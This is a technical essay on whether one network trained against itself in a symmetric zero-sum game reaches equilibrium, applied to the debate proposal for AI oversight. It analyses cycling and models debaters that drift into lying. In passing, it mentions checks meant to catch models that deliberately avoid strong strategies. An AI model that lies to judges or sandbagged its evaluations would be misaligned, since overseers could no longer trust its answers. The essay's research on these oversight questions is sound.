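# Training one network against itself in a symmetric zero-sum game: does it reach equilibrium?

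## The game, the shared network and the equilibrium that debate needs

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against itself. After each batch of games, the training algorithm makes the choices that led to wins more likely, and the updated program plays the next batch. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level this way (Murphy 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Researchers have since used self-play to train simulated soccer players and large language models.

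Self-play is also part of debate, an AI safety proposal in which two AI debaters compete to convince a human judge and training rewards the one the judge picks. Its proposers hoped that honest argument would be the winning strategy, which would let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. This hope concerns the game's equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by arguing differently. Whether a network trained against itself reaches such an equilibrium and stays there is a separate question that predates debate.

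### Zero-sum games and exploitability

A two-player game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains the other loses. Write f(x, y) for the payoff to a player who uses strategy x against an opponent who uses y. The opponent receives −f(x, y), and each player tries to maximize their own payoff. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' strategies flips the sign of the payoff, so that f(x, y) = −f(y, x) and neither position has an advantage. Setting y equal to x gives f(x, x) = −f(x, x), so f(x, x) = 0 and any strategy, however bad, breaks even against itself.

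Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. In the table below, the rows are a player's choices, the columns are the opponent's, and the entries are the player's payoffs.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In a symmetric zero-sum game, the payoff matrix A satisfies A = −Aᵀ, so swapping the two players' choices reverses the sign of the payoff. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each choice, and its payoff is the average of the matrix entries, weighted by both players' probabilities.

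A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing their own strategy while the other player's stays the same. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has one, if players may choose at random among their options. In a symmetric game both seats are worth the same, and since the two payoffs add up to zero, each seat is worth zero. A player with an equilibrium strategy therefore never loses on average, whatever the opponent does, and two players who both use that strategy are in equilibrium with each other. This is called a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and it is the natural target for a single network that plays both sides.

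Exploitability measures the distance from that target. It is the most that an opponent can win, on average, against a fixed strategy x, or the maximum of f(y, x) over all replies y. Against a player who always chooses rock, rock earns 0, scissors loses 1 and paper wins 1, so the exploitability is 1, the worst possible. Against a player who chooses each move a third of the time, every reply wins as often as it loses, so the exploitability is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is paper, which wins 1/2 of the time and loses 1/4, so the exploitability is 1/4.

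In a large game, nobody can check every reply. Murphy notes that the best reply can be hard to find, and that researchers instead train an attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning. The amount this attacker wins is a lower bound on what the best reply would win, because a stronger attacker might have won more.

### One network on both sides

In chess, one network can play both White and Black if the program rearranges the input so that the current player's pieces always appear in the same place. A single set of parameters θ then determines both players' moves and receives the updates from both. Each player can treat the opponent as part of the environment, so the standard algorithms for a single learner apply, but this environment changes with every update. The network's average payoff also doesn't show whether it has improved or returned to earlier strategies, because a strategy always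 breaks even against itself and the average therefore stays at zero throughout training.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the circling happens. Suppose the network plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Against that mix, paper scores +1/4 on average, rock 0 and scissors −1/4, so training shifts probability from scissors to paper. Before long paper is the most common move, and scissors scores best. Once scissors becomes the most common, rock scores best. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) reports experiments in which the naive method circled the equilibrium, where each move has probability one third, without settling on it.

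Although the strategy keeps cycling, its average does converge. The strategy after each training update is called an iterate. The last iterate is the final strategy, and the average iterate is the mean of all the strategies produced during training. Suppose a player plays only rock for the first third of training, only paper for the second and only scissors for the last. Its exploitability is 1 throughout, but its average strategy plays each move one third of the time and has an exploitability of 0.

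The classical theorems concern the player's average strategy. They use regret, which is the total payoff the best single strategy would have received over the whole run minus the total the player received. In symmetric self-play the player's total is zero, so regret is the highest total that one fixed strategy could have received against the sequence of strategies played. Dividing regret by the number of rounds T gives the exploitability of the average strategy, so this average approaches equilibrium if regret grows more slowly than T.

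In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) studied the case closest to a shared network, in which both players start from the same strategy and follow the same rule, so they stay identical in every round. For a family of games that extends rock-paper-scissors to any number of choices, they proved that gradient descent with a large enough constant step has regret of order √T after T rounds from almost every starting point. The exploitability of the average strategy therefore shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √T. But they also cite an earlier result by Bailey and Piliouras that, with constant steps, the strategies actually played move away from an equilibrium that mixes all the choices and towards the edge of the strategy space, where some choices have dropped out.

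A good average is of limited use for deploying a network. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the players actually play the last iterate, which can cycle or behave chaotically while the average converges. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) observes that practitioners of deep reinforcement learning keep the last network and no average over parameters. One reason is that a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights. The midpoint between the weights of a network that plays rock and one that plays scissors need not play each half the time, and it may not play sensibly at all. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts such problems among those where averaging the iterates is impossible. A developer could instead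 store every checkpoint and draw one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture. Both are expensive with a large language model, and the system that answers users is usually a last iterate.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, so the game is zero-sum. After training, the debate can be dropped and users just receive the answer.

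Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not the full list of considerations for either place. Similarly, a novice who could not evaluate a position in Go can learn something about it by watching two masters play it out and counting the score. Irving and colleagues back the analogy with a theorem from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial-time checks can verify answers directly only for problems in NP, but with optimal play by both debaters the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is far larger.

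The debaters should be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues point out that using the same weights for both achieves this. The speaking order still makes the game asymmetric, so they suggest simultaneous statements or a pair of debates with the order reversed. Tossing a coin to decide who speaks first also restores symmetry on average. If g(x, y) is the payoff to x when x speaks first, then x's average payoff is ½g(x, y) − ½g(y, x), which changes sign when x and y are swapped. Debate with shared weights is then a symmetric zero-sum game as defined above.

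### Honesty at equilibrium, and the way there

The case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. They separately hope that some version of gradient descent, such as self-play, can find an approximate equilibrium and that training is stable around it. If only the first hope is right, debate would have an honest equilibrium, but training might never reach it or might not stay there.

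The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" tests only whether good play is honest. A judge network was trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, with 59.4% accuracy. Two players then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit fixed in advance, and the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Both players chose their pixels by tree search with full access to the judge. Neither player was trained, so the experiment offers no evidence about whether gradient training would find such play.

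Irving and colleagues imagined how training might become unstable. Both debaters become honest, learning to point out flaws along the way. Because neither lies any more, they forget how to expose lies. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

They give no mathematical model of this cycle, but we can build a toy one in which a debater is either alert (honest and able to expose lies), unguarded (honest but unable to expose them) or lying.

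| | Alert | Unguarded | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Unguarded | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Lying | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Two alert debaters are in equilibrium, because a liar who meets an alert opponent loses. But against an honest opponent, an unguarded debater does as well as an alert one, so training doesn't reward keeping the skill of exposing lies. If chance drift leaves the network unguarded more than half the time, lying wins on average and training will bring it back. The problem is worse if alertness is a disadvantage against honest opponents. For example, an unguarded debater might use the same capacity to argue a little more fluently, and so beat an alert one by a small margin c. The game then becomes rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. Its only equilibrium mixes all three forms and lies with probability c/(2 + c), or about 5% of the time when c is 0.1. Under that assumption,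 the hope that debaters are honest at equilibrium fails slightly, and the tendency to cycle is built into the game.

Irving and colleagues did not claim to rule out the cycle. Existing results with self-play gave them hope, but they wrote that "we do not know of any theory" that explains why it should converge stably to optimal play. They added that a pool of opponents from earlier stages of training sometimes prevents bad cycles, though this is not guaranteed. Murphy reports a proof that self-play converges in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, but warns that in games with hidden information, such as poker, it can oscillate and produce strategies that are easy to exploit. The proof may not apply to debate by turns, even though such debate resembles chess. Irving and colleagues note that a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information act like one of imperfect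 information, and every real debater has limited capacity.

Theorists have since made more progress on showing that the equilibrium is honest than on showing that training reaches it. The 2018 theorem allowed the debaters unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, but they assumed that self-play would train the models to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, addressed dishonest arguments whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate. They count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of its game leads to correct answers on almost all questions, so their definition doesn't cover a network that has not reached an equilibrium.

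In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Its first key claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. To support this claim, a developer would have to show that a pair of models of practical size can be in equilibrium at all, that training has converged locally, and that the point it converged to is close to a global equilibrium. They suggest diminishing returns from further training as evidence of convergence. In a symmetric game with shared weights, these returns have to be measured against outside opponents, because the network's average reward against itself is always zero. They also concede that they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck at a local optimum. One of their proposed checks is more promising.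 It freezes one debater, continues training the other against it, and tests whether the frozen one starts to lose. This in effect measures exploitability, though they intend it to catch models that deliberately avoid exploring strong strategies.

Researchers hold five views on what self-play needs to reach equilibrium, and some hold more than one. Some think plain self-play is enough, because in the games that matter the cycles stay small or die away, as they seem to have done in chess and Go. Others think the update rule needs correcting, for instance by counting the latest payoff twice, so that the players approach the equilibrium instead of circling it. A third view is that the game should be regularised with a penalty that pulls each player towards a reference strategy, which Savcı describes as a now-standard fix. Some favour training against past opponents, citing the observation in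 *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that a player that beats its latest self has not necessarily improved against anyone else. The most sceptical view is that no training rule is guaranteed to work for every game, so only direct tests of the finished network can give assurance.

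## What sharing the weights does to the gradient

Self-play repeatedly updates one set of parameters θ, and the five views differ on where those updates lead. A short calculation using the game's symmetry gives the update. Near an equilibrium, a shared network behaves just as two separate networks would. Sharing the weights causes a difficulty of its own only when the two sides of the game have different roles.

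### Why the opponent has to be a frozen copy

When a network plays itself, its payoff is f(θ, θ), which is zero for every θ. Write ∇₁f for the gradient of f in the player's own parameters and ∇₂f for its gradient in the opponent's. Because f(θ, θ) never changes, its total derivative is zero, and the chain rule gives

∇₁f(θ, θ) + ∇₂f(θ, θ) = 0.

Because both players share the weights θ, any change in θ that helps one helps the other equally. An algorithm that differentiates through both sides therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero and learns nothing.

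Suppose a network playing rock-paper-scissors against itself chooses rock in the first seat and scissors in the second. Ordinary policy-gradient training credits each seat's result to that seat's own move, so rock becomes more likely and scissors less likely. If the algorithm instead credited the first seat's win to both moves, both would become more likely. The mirror-image game, with scissors in the first seat and rock in the second, is equally common and would make both moves less likely by the same amount, so the updates would cancel on average.

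*Best Response Shaping*, by Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), proved this for games of many moves. They were mainly interested in games with room for cooperation, where the two-sided gradient is useful. In a symmetric game that isn't zero-sum, this gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for two players who share their rewards, so it trains a network to cooperate with itself. In a zero-sum game, the gradient vanishes because there is no joint gain to share.

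The remedy is to treat the opponent as a frozen copy. The self-play gradient v(θ) is the gradient of f(x, y) in x alone, evaluated at x = y = θ. Each training step moves θ to θ + ηv(θ), where η is the step size, and then refreshes the copy. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes using this procedure to train language models on games. The opponent is a copy of the current model through which no gradient flows, and the update adds the gradients from the two seats. The sum is 2v(θ), which has the same direction as v(θ), because the second seat's gradient in its own parameters, −∇₂f(θ, θ), equals v(θ) by the equation above.

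The argument also works for asymmetric games, as long as f(θ, θ) is constant. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, use this in a game where one side offers a user k responses, the other offers ℓ, and the user picks a favourite. The side with more responses has an advantage, but if all the responses come from the same model and there are no ties, the first side wins with probability k/(k + ℓ) whatever that model is. So the two gradients are again exact opposites, and one network can play both sides.

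### Pull and rotation

Whether the steps lead anywhere depends on how v changes from place to place. Suppose θ moves by a small amount δ. Both the player and its frozen copy move, so v changes for two reasons, and to first order the change is (S + A)δ. The matrix S contains the second derivatives of f in the player's own parameters. The matrix A contains the cross derivatives, one in the player's parameters and one in the opponent's. (A no longer stands for a payoff table.)

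S is symmetric because it is a matrix of second derivatives in one set of variables. A is antisymmetric because f(x, y) = −f(y, x). Differentiating this identity shows that ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ at (x, y) equals −∂²f/∂xⱼ∂yᵢ at (y, x). When x = y = θ, the two points coincide and these derivatives are the entries of A, so Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ.

Let δ now be the displacement from a rest point θ*, where v is zero. Near θ*, with very small steps, the squared distance |δ|² changes at the rate 2δᵀSδ + 2δᵀAδ. The second term is always zero because A is antisymmetric, so only S can move the network towards the rest point or away from it, while A moves it sideways, around the point.

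Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, introduced this split for games with any number of players. They call it a generalised Helmholtz decomposition, after the theorem in physics that separates a vector field into a part without rotation and a part without sources. The derivative matrix of any game's gradient field can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix. In a symmetric zero-sum game with shared weights, these two parts are the own-parameter and cross-parameter derivatives.

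In the first of two pure cases, A is zero everywhere. The game is then a potential game, meaning that v is the gradient of a single function, and training climbs that function as in ordinary optimisation. An example is a game in which the better-rated player wins by the difference in ratings. Its payoff is f(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) for some rating r, so the cross derivatives vanish and v is the gradient of r.

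If S is zero everywhere, the game is what Letcher and colleagues call a Hamiltonian game. Along the path of training, ½|v|² changes at the rate vᵀ(S + A)v, which is zero when S is zero. The length of v therefore stays constant, like energy in mechanics, and with very small steps a network that starts away from a rest point can never reach one.

Most games mix the two, but Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*, warn that a game can't in general be written as the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game, because Hamiltonian games are a very small class. In a Hamiltonian game, the derivative of Aᵢⱼ in θₖ is a second derivative of vᵢ, so it stays the same when j and k trade places. It also changes sign when i and j trade places. Only zero satisfies both conditions, so A must be the same everywhere. A Hamiltonian game therefore can't account for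 rotation that is faster in one region than in another. S and A describe the game near a point, and the balance between them can change during training.

### One network or two copies

A developer could instead train two separate networks, x and y, each on its own gradient. The gradient for y is −∇₂f(x, y), which by symmetry equals ∇₁f(y, x), the rule for x with x and y swapped. If both networks start from the same parameters and use exact gradients, they stay identical. Lazarsfeld and colleagues study this setting and trace such symmetric learning back to von Neumann's 1928 work and to papers from 1950. Cai and Zheng conclude that there is no need to store two networks.

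Real gradients are noisy, so two copies would drift apart. To see whether that matters, suppose both are close to a symmetric equilibrium. The derivative matrix for the pair is

| | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on x's gradient | S | A |
| Effect on y's gradient | A | S |

Adding the two rows shows that the average displacement of x and y evolves according to S + A, as for a shared network, and subtracting them shows that the gap between x and y evolves according to S − A. In each case, a displacement shrinks if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive, while the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Transposing leaves S unchanged and flips the sign of A, so S − A is the transpose of S + A and therefore has the same eigenvalues.

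The two separate copies therefore have the same eigenvalues as the shared network, each counted twice. They spiral in or out at the same rates as the shared network, and when they spiral in, the gap between them closes. So sharing weights neither causes nor removes local instability in a symmetric zero-sum game.

The result depends on the game being zero-sum. In Chicken, which is not, two drivers race towards each other, and staying on course is the better choice only if the other driver is likely to swerve. At equilibrium each stays on course with some probability p*. If the drivers stay on course with probabilities p and q, the first driver's gradient is proportional to p* − q. A shared network has q = p, so it converges to p*. With two separate networks the gap p − q grows, because the bolder driver makes the other more cautious, until one always swerves and the other never does. Sharing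 stabilises training here because the cross derivative is symmetric rather than antisymmetric, which gives the average and the gap different eigenvalues. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) treats identical starts as a separate case, in which the two players reduce to a one-variable system that converges to the mixed equilibrium if the step is small enough.

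Far from equilibrium, two separate networks might settle on different strategies, whereas a shared network has to play the same strategy on both sides. In a symmetric zero-sum game, this restriction does no harm if the two strategies form an equilibrium, because either strategy is then also in equilibrium with a copy of itself.

### A game that only rotates

The simplest game with rotation gives each player two numbers and the payoff

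f(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

θ needs at least two numbers, because the only 1×1 antisymmetric matrix is zero. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* calls this game the disc game when the players must choose points in a disc around the origin. Three evenly spaced points on a circle around the origin beat one another in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do. The origin ties with every point and is the equilibrium. If the disc has radius 1, the best reply to θ wins |θ|, so θ's exploitability is its distance from the origin.

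The self-play gradient is v(θ) = (θ₂, −θ₁), which has the same length as θ and is perpendicular to it. The symmetric part of its Jacobian, S, is zero, and the antisymmetric part, A, is a pure rotation, so with infinitely small steps the network's parameters move in a circle around the origin.

Actual steps are finite and follow the tangent of the circle, so each one ends slightly outside it. By Pythagoras, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, and after 100 steps the network is at 1.64 times its starting distance. Steps of 0.01 cover the same path in 1,000 steps and increase the distance by only 5%, but the network never moves inward, however small the steps are.

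We can also penalize distance from the origin by subtracting (a/2)|x|² from the player's payoff and adding (a/2)|y|². The game stays symmetric and zero-sum, and the payoff is now concave in a player's own parameters, with strength a. S becomes −a times the identity matrix, and the eigenvalues of S + A are −a ± i, so with infinitely small steps the network spirals into the equilibrium for any positive a.

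With finite steps, the pull has to outweigh the outward drift. One step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − ηa)² + η² = 1 − 2ηa + η²(1 + a²),

which is less than 1 only if η < 2a/(1 + a²). This is a case of a general rule that Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derived for simultaneous gradient steps. Every eigenvalue λ must have a negative real part, and η must be smaller than 2|Re λ|/|λ|².

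The table shows the effect of a. The last column assumes the best possible step, η = a/(1 + a²).

| Concavity a | Steps must be smaller than | Distance after 100 steps of 0.1, starting from 1 | Fewest steps that halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no step converges | 1.64 | never |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.49 | about 13,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.61 | 140 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00005 | 2 |

When a is small, reducing it tenfold makes training take a hundred times as long. So an equilibrium can be stable in theory but out of reach in practice, either because the developer's step size is above the limit or because convergence takes too long.

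Mescheder and colleagues found weak pull and strong rotation in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces data and another tries to tell that data from real examples. On a toy problem with eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, plain gradient updates were still jumping between clusters after 20,000 steps. Near the equilibrium, which they reached with a corrected update, most eigenvalues of the uncorrected field lay very close to the imaginary axis. However, a GAN is not a symmetric game. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* points out that putting one network's weights into the other would make no sense. The measurement shows that neural networks can have this problem, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in self-play.

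### Rest points that are not equilibria

Even if training settles, it may not have reached an equilibrium. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that every smooth antisymmetric f on a closed, bounded and convex set of strategies has a symmetric first-order equilibrium, where neither player can gain to first order by a small change. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which requires those conditions on the set. Without bounds, there may be no such point. For example, if f(x, y) = x − y and x can be any number, v is 1 everywhere and training never settles.

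A first-order equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy. In Cai and Zheng's basic preference game, payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, so every point that a gradient step leaves unchanged is a Nash equilibrium. Payoffs are generally not concave in a network's weights, so the most one can check locally is S. Mescheder and colleagues show that, in a zero-sum game, a rest point where S pulls inward in every direction is a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain from a small deviation. Gradient steps that start near such a point also converge to it if they are small enough.

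*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (2018) asks the converse question, whether the points where gradient training settles are always local solutions of the game. They are not, and sharing the weights doesn't help. Take

f(x, y) = ½(x₁² − y₁²) − (3/2)(x₂² − y₂²) + 3(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁).

At the origin, S pushes outward along the first coordinate with strength 1 and pulls inward along the second with strength 3. Rotation keeps moving the network from the first direction into the second, where the inward pull outweighs the outward push. The eigenvalues are −1 ± i√5, so training spirals into the origin if the step size is below 1/3. But the origin is not an equilibrium, because an opponent who plays (t, 0) against the network frozen there wins t²/2.

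Letcher and colleagues give a similar example for two separate players and consider such points acceptable, arguing that a player who deviates gains at first but loses out once the opponent responds. This defence is fair while both players are still learning, but less convincing for debate, where the theorems about honesty concern equilibria and the finished network no longer adapts. Buhl and colleagues propose a check that freezes one debater and keeps training the other. It could expose such a rest point if random variation first moved the debater still training away from the origin, where its gradient is zero.

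### Games with two roles

In many games the two sides have different roles. For example, one debater speaks first, and one poker player bets first. Let u(a, b) be the payoff to the first role when it plays with parameters a and the second role plays with b. The second role receives −u. Assigning the roles by coin toss, as with speaking order in debate, makes the game symmetric. The self-play gradient is then the average of the gradient of u with respect to a and the gradient of −u with respect to b.

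If the roles use separate parameters, so that θ = (a, b), the two gradients affect different parts of θ and cannot interfere. Self-play is then ordinary min-max training, in which a ascends u while b descends it, at half speed because the network plays each role half the time. For example, if u(a, b) = ab, the symmetrised payoff is ½(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁), which is the rotation game with its payoff halved. Letcher and colleagues use ab as their minimal example of cycling.

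If the roles share parameters, their gradients can cancel. Suppose a and b measure how much detail the first and second debaters volunteer. Detail helps the first speaker, who has a case to build, but hurts the second, who gives the opponent more to attack. The first speaker's payoff could then be u(a, b) = a + b, and the second's −u. If the network uses one setting θ for both roles, so that a = b = θ, the first role's gradient is +1 and the second's is −1. Their average is zero, so θ never moves, although the first role would do better with a higher value and the second with a lower one.

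In this case the symmetrised payoff is ½(x + y) − ½(y + x) = 0, so training has no better value of θ to find, and no network of this kind can exploit another. But if a and b must lie between −1 and 1, an opponent that can set them separately wins 1 on average against every θ by playing 1 in the first role and −1 in the second. Measured only against opponents that cannot set a and b separately, exploitability would be zero.

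Partial conflict is more common than exact cancellation. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two roles' gradients with respect to the shared parameters. A small step along their average changes the first role's payoff against a frozen opponent in proportion to |g₁|² + g₁·g₂. If g₂ points the opposite way from g₁ and is large enough, this change is negative, and the first role gets worse while the second improves. For example, if u(a, b) = a + 3b and a = b = θ, the step reduces θ, which lowers the first role's payoff by 1 for every 3 that the second gains.

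A network can avoid the conflict if its input includes its role and some of its parameters respond to that input. Let a = θ + φ and b = θ − φ, where φ is such a parameter. With u(a, b) = a + b, the symmetrised payoff is then the player's φ minus the opponent's φ. The gradient in θ is still zero, but φ grows steadily and the roles separate. Language models usually get their role from the prompt. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses a single model for both sides and specifies the side in a system prompt. *SPIRAL* (2025) also uses one set of parameters for both roles. How much the role gradients conflict in such a model depends on how differently it processes the two prompts.

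The training code can also cancel the gradient when the game does not. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* for a case where a single output receives a reward of r in one role and −r in the other.

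## The view that plain self-play is enough

Plain self-play follows the self-play gradient v(θ), or a close variant, without a correction, a penalty or stored opponents. Its defenders can point to games in which a player that beats its current self also improves against everyone else. When that fails and the strategies cycle, defenders can still cite the average strategy, which approaches equilibrium under much weaker conditions.

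### Games where beating yourself is progress

A game is transitive if f(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) for some rating r, as in the rating example of the previous section. The gradient in x is then the same against every opponent, so a small step that helps the network against its current copy helps it by the same amount against every other player.

Few real payoffs are exact differences of ratings, because nobody can win more than 100% of the time. In a monotonic game, the payoff is an increasing function σ of the rating difference, and σ can level off. In the Elo system used in chess, for example, a player whose rating is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), with suitable units. The gradient is now σ′(d) times the gradient of r, so the best direction is still the same against all opponents and only the gradient's length varies.

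*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* uses this to explain why self-play works better than training against a fixed opponent. When the players are equal, σ′ is 0.25, but once the learner is five units ahead it is 0.0066, so the learning signal is almost 40 times weaker. Training against a copy that improves along with the learner keeps the signal at full strength. Self-play in such a game can't cycle, but like any gradient method it can still stop at a local maximum of r.

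The same paper proves that, given a compact set of players and a probability distribution over them, every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The transitive part is r(x) − r(y), where the rating r(x) is x's average payoff against players drawn from that distribution. The cyclic part is the rest of the payoff, c(x, y) = f(x, y) − r(x) + r(y). It averages to zero for every player, so a player's gains against some opponents are offset by losses to others.

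The toy debate game from the first section shows that a payoff table can contain a cycle that isn't obvious. An alert debater beats a liar, a liar beats an unguarded debater, and the two honest types tie. If all three types are equally common, the ratings are 1/3 for alert, 0 for lying and −1/3 for unguarded.

| | Payoff | Transitive component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert against unguarded | 0 | +2/3 | −2/3 |
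| Alert against lying | +1 | +1/3 | +2/3 |
| Unguarded against lying | −1 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

The cyclic component is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 2/3, even though an alert debater never loses in the full game. The split between transitive and cyclic components also depends on the mix of debaters. If half are alert, half are unguarded and none lie, all three types have a rating of zero and the whole game counts as cyclic. So the theorem alone doesn't show that the transitive component dominates in any particular game.

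*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) gives a better argument for this view. It studies players that resemble one another, as successive checkpoints of one network do. Near a point z, a smooth payoff between players x and y is approximately v(z)·(x − y), a difference of ratings. Cycles enter only at second order, through the antisymmetric part A. If the players lie within a distance κ of z, differences in rating are of order κ and the cyclic component is at most of order κ². Cebra and Strang prove that, as κ shrinks, the probability of finding any cycle among a fixed number of such players goes to zero.

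The proof requires v(z) to be non-zero. Where v vanishes, the rating differences also shrink like κ², so the cyclic share of the game need not shrink as the players become more similar. This happens at any equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, so the argument weakens as training approaches one.

Checkpoints that each beat their recent predecessors can also form a cycle. In the rotation game of the previous section, each checkpoint beats every checkpoint less than half a turn behind it and loses to those further back. A developer who tested only against recent checkpoints would see steady progress. How cyclic real games are is an empirical question, and the answer matters mainly to the case for keeping past opponents.

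### Why the average approaches equilibrium

The argument about averages doesn't need a transitive game. In symmetric self-play, as the first section explained, regret is the most that one fixed strategy could have earned over the whole run, and dividing it by the number of rounds T gives the exploitability of the average strategy x̄. This holds because f is linear in the opponent's mixed strategy, so the total payoff against the strategies x₁, …, x_T is T times the payoff against their average:

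R_T = maxₓ Σ f(x, xₜ) = T · maxₓ f(x, x̄).

If the regret R_T grows more slowly than T, the exploitability of the average therefore goes to zero.

Many learning rules keep regret over T rounds to the order of √T against any sequence of opponents, if the step size is proportional to 1/√T. One is multiplicative weights, which multiplies the probability of each choice by a factor exponential in its latest payoff. A developer who uses such a rule doesn't need to know how cyclic the game is.

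### Circling in rock-paper-scissors

With infinitely small steps, multiplicative weights becomes the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution. The probability of each choice grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff, which in symmetric self-play is zero. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Rock earns p₃ − p₂ against this mixture, and the other payoffs follow in the same way, so

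(ln p₁)′ = p₃ − p₂, (ln p₂)′ = p₁ − p₃, (ln p₃)′ = p₂ − p₁.

The three right-hand sides add up to zero, so the product p₁p₂p₃ never changes. The product is 1/27 at the equilibrium, where each probability is one third, and smaller everywhere else, so a network that starts elsewhere can never reach the equilibrium. If it starts at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), where the product is 1/32, its strategy follows a closed loop, with each probability moving between 19% and 50%. Its exploitability rises and falls but never drops below 0.13.

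The average strategy over a full lap is still exactly the equilibrium. After one lap ln p₁ returns to its starting value, so p₃ − p₂ must have averaged zero. The same is true of the other two differences, so all three probabilities have the same average.

Researchers already knew of similar conservation laws for two separate players, but their proofs applied to typical pairs of starting points and did not cover a single strategy that plays against itself. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, treated that case. If a symmetric zero-sum game has an equilibrium x* that mixes all the choices, the sum of x*ᵢ ln pᵢ stays constant, where pᵢ is the strategy's probability of playing choice i. From almost every starting point, the strategy then returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. If the game has no such equilibrium, the probability of every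 choice that no equilibrium uses goes to zero.

The second case favors plain self-play. In the toy debate game, when alert and unguarded debaters tie, no equilibrium includes lying, so lying dies out from any starting mixture of all three types. This assumes exact updates, without the chance drift that could leave the network unguarded again. If unguarded debaters instead beat alert ones by a small margin c, the equilibrium mixes all three types, and the conserved quantity is the product of the alert probability, the unguarded probability, and the lying probability raised to the power c.

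With c = 0.1 and the three strategies starting at one third each, the lying rate repeatedly falls to about 1 in 10,000 and climbs back to a third. At equilibrium, the debaters would lie about 5% of the time. An audit could find anything from almost no lies to lies in a third of debates, depending on when it was run.

The conservation law does not hold in real training, which takes finite steps. With step size ε, multiplicative weights multiplies each move's probability by e^(εu), where u is that move's payoff, and then divides all three results by their sum Z. The payoffs in rock-paper-scissors add up to zero, so the exponential factors multiply to 1 and the product of the probabilities is divided by Z³. Z is the average of e^(εu), weighted by the moves' probabilities, and the average payoff under the same weights is zero. Because the exponential function curves upwards, Z is greater than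 1 unless all the payoffs are equal, which happens only at equilibrium. The product therefore shrinks at every step that starts away from equilibrium.

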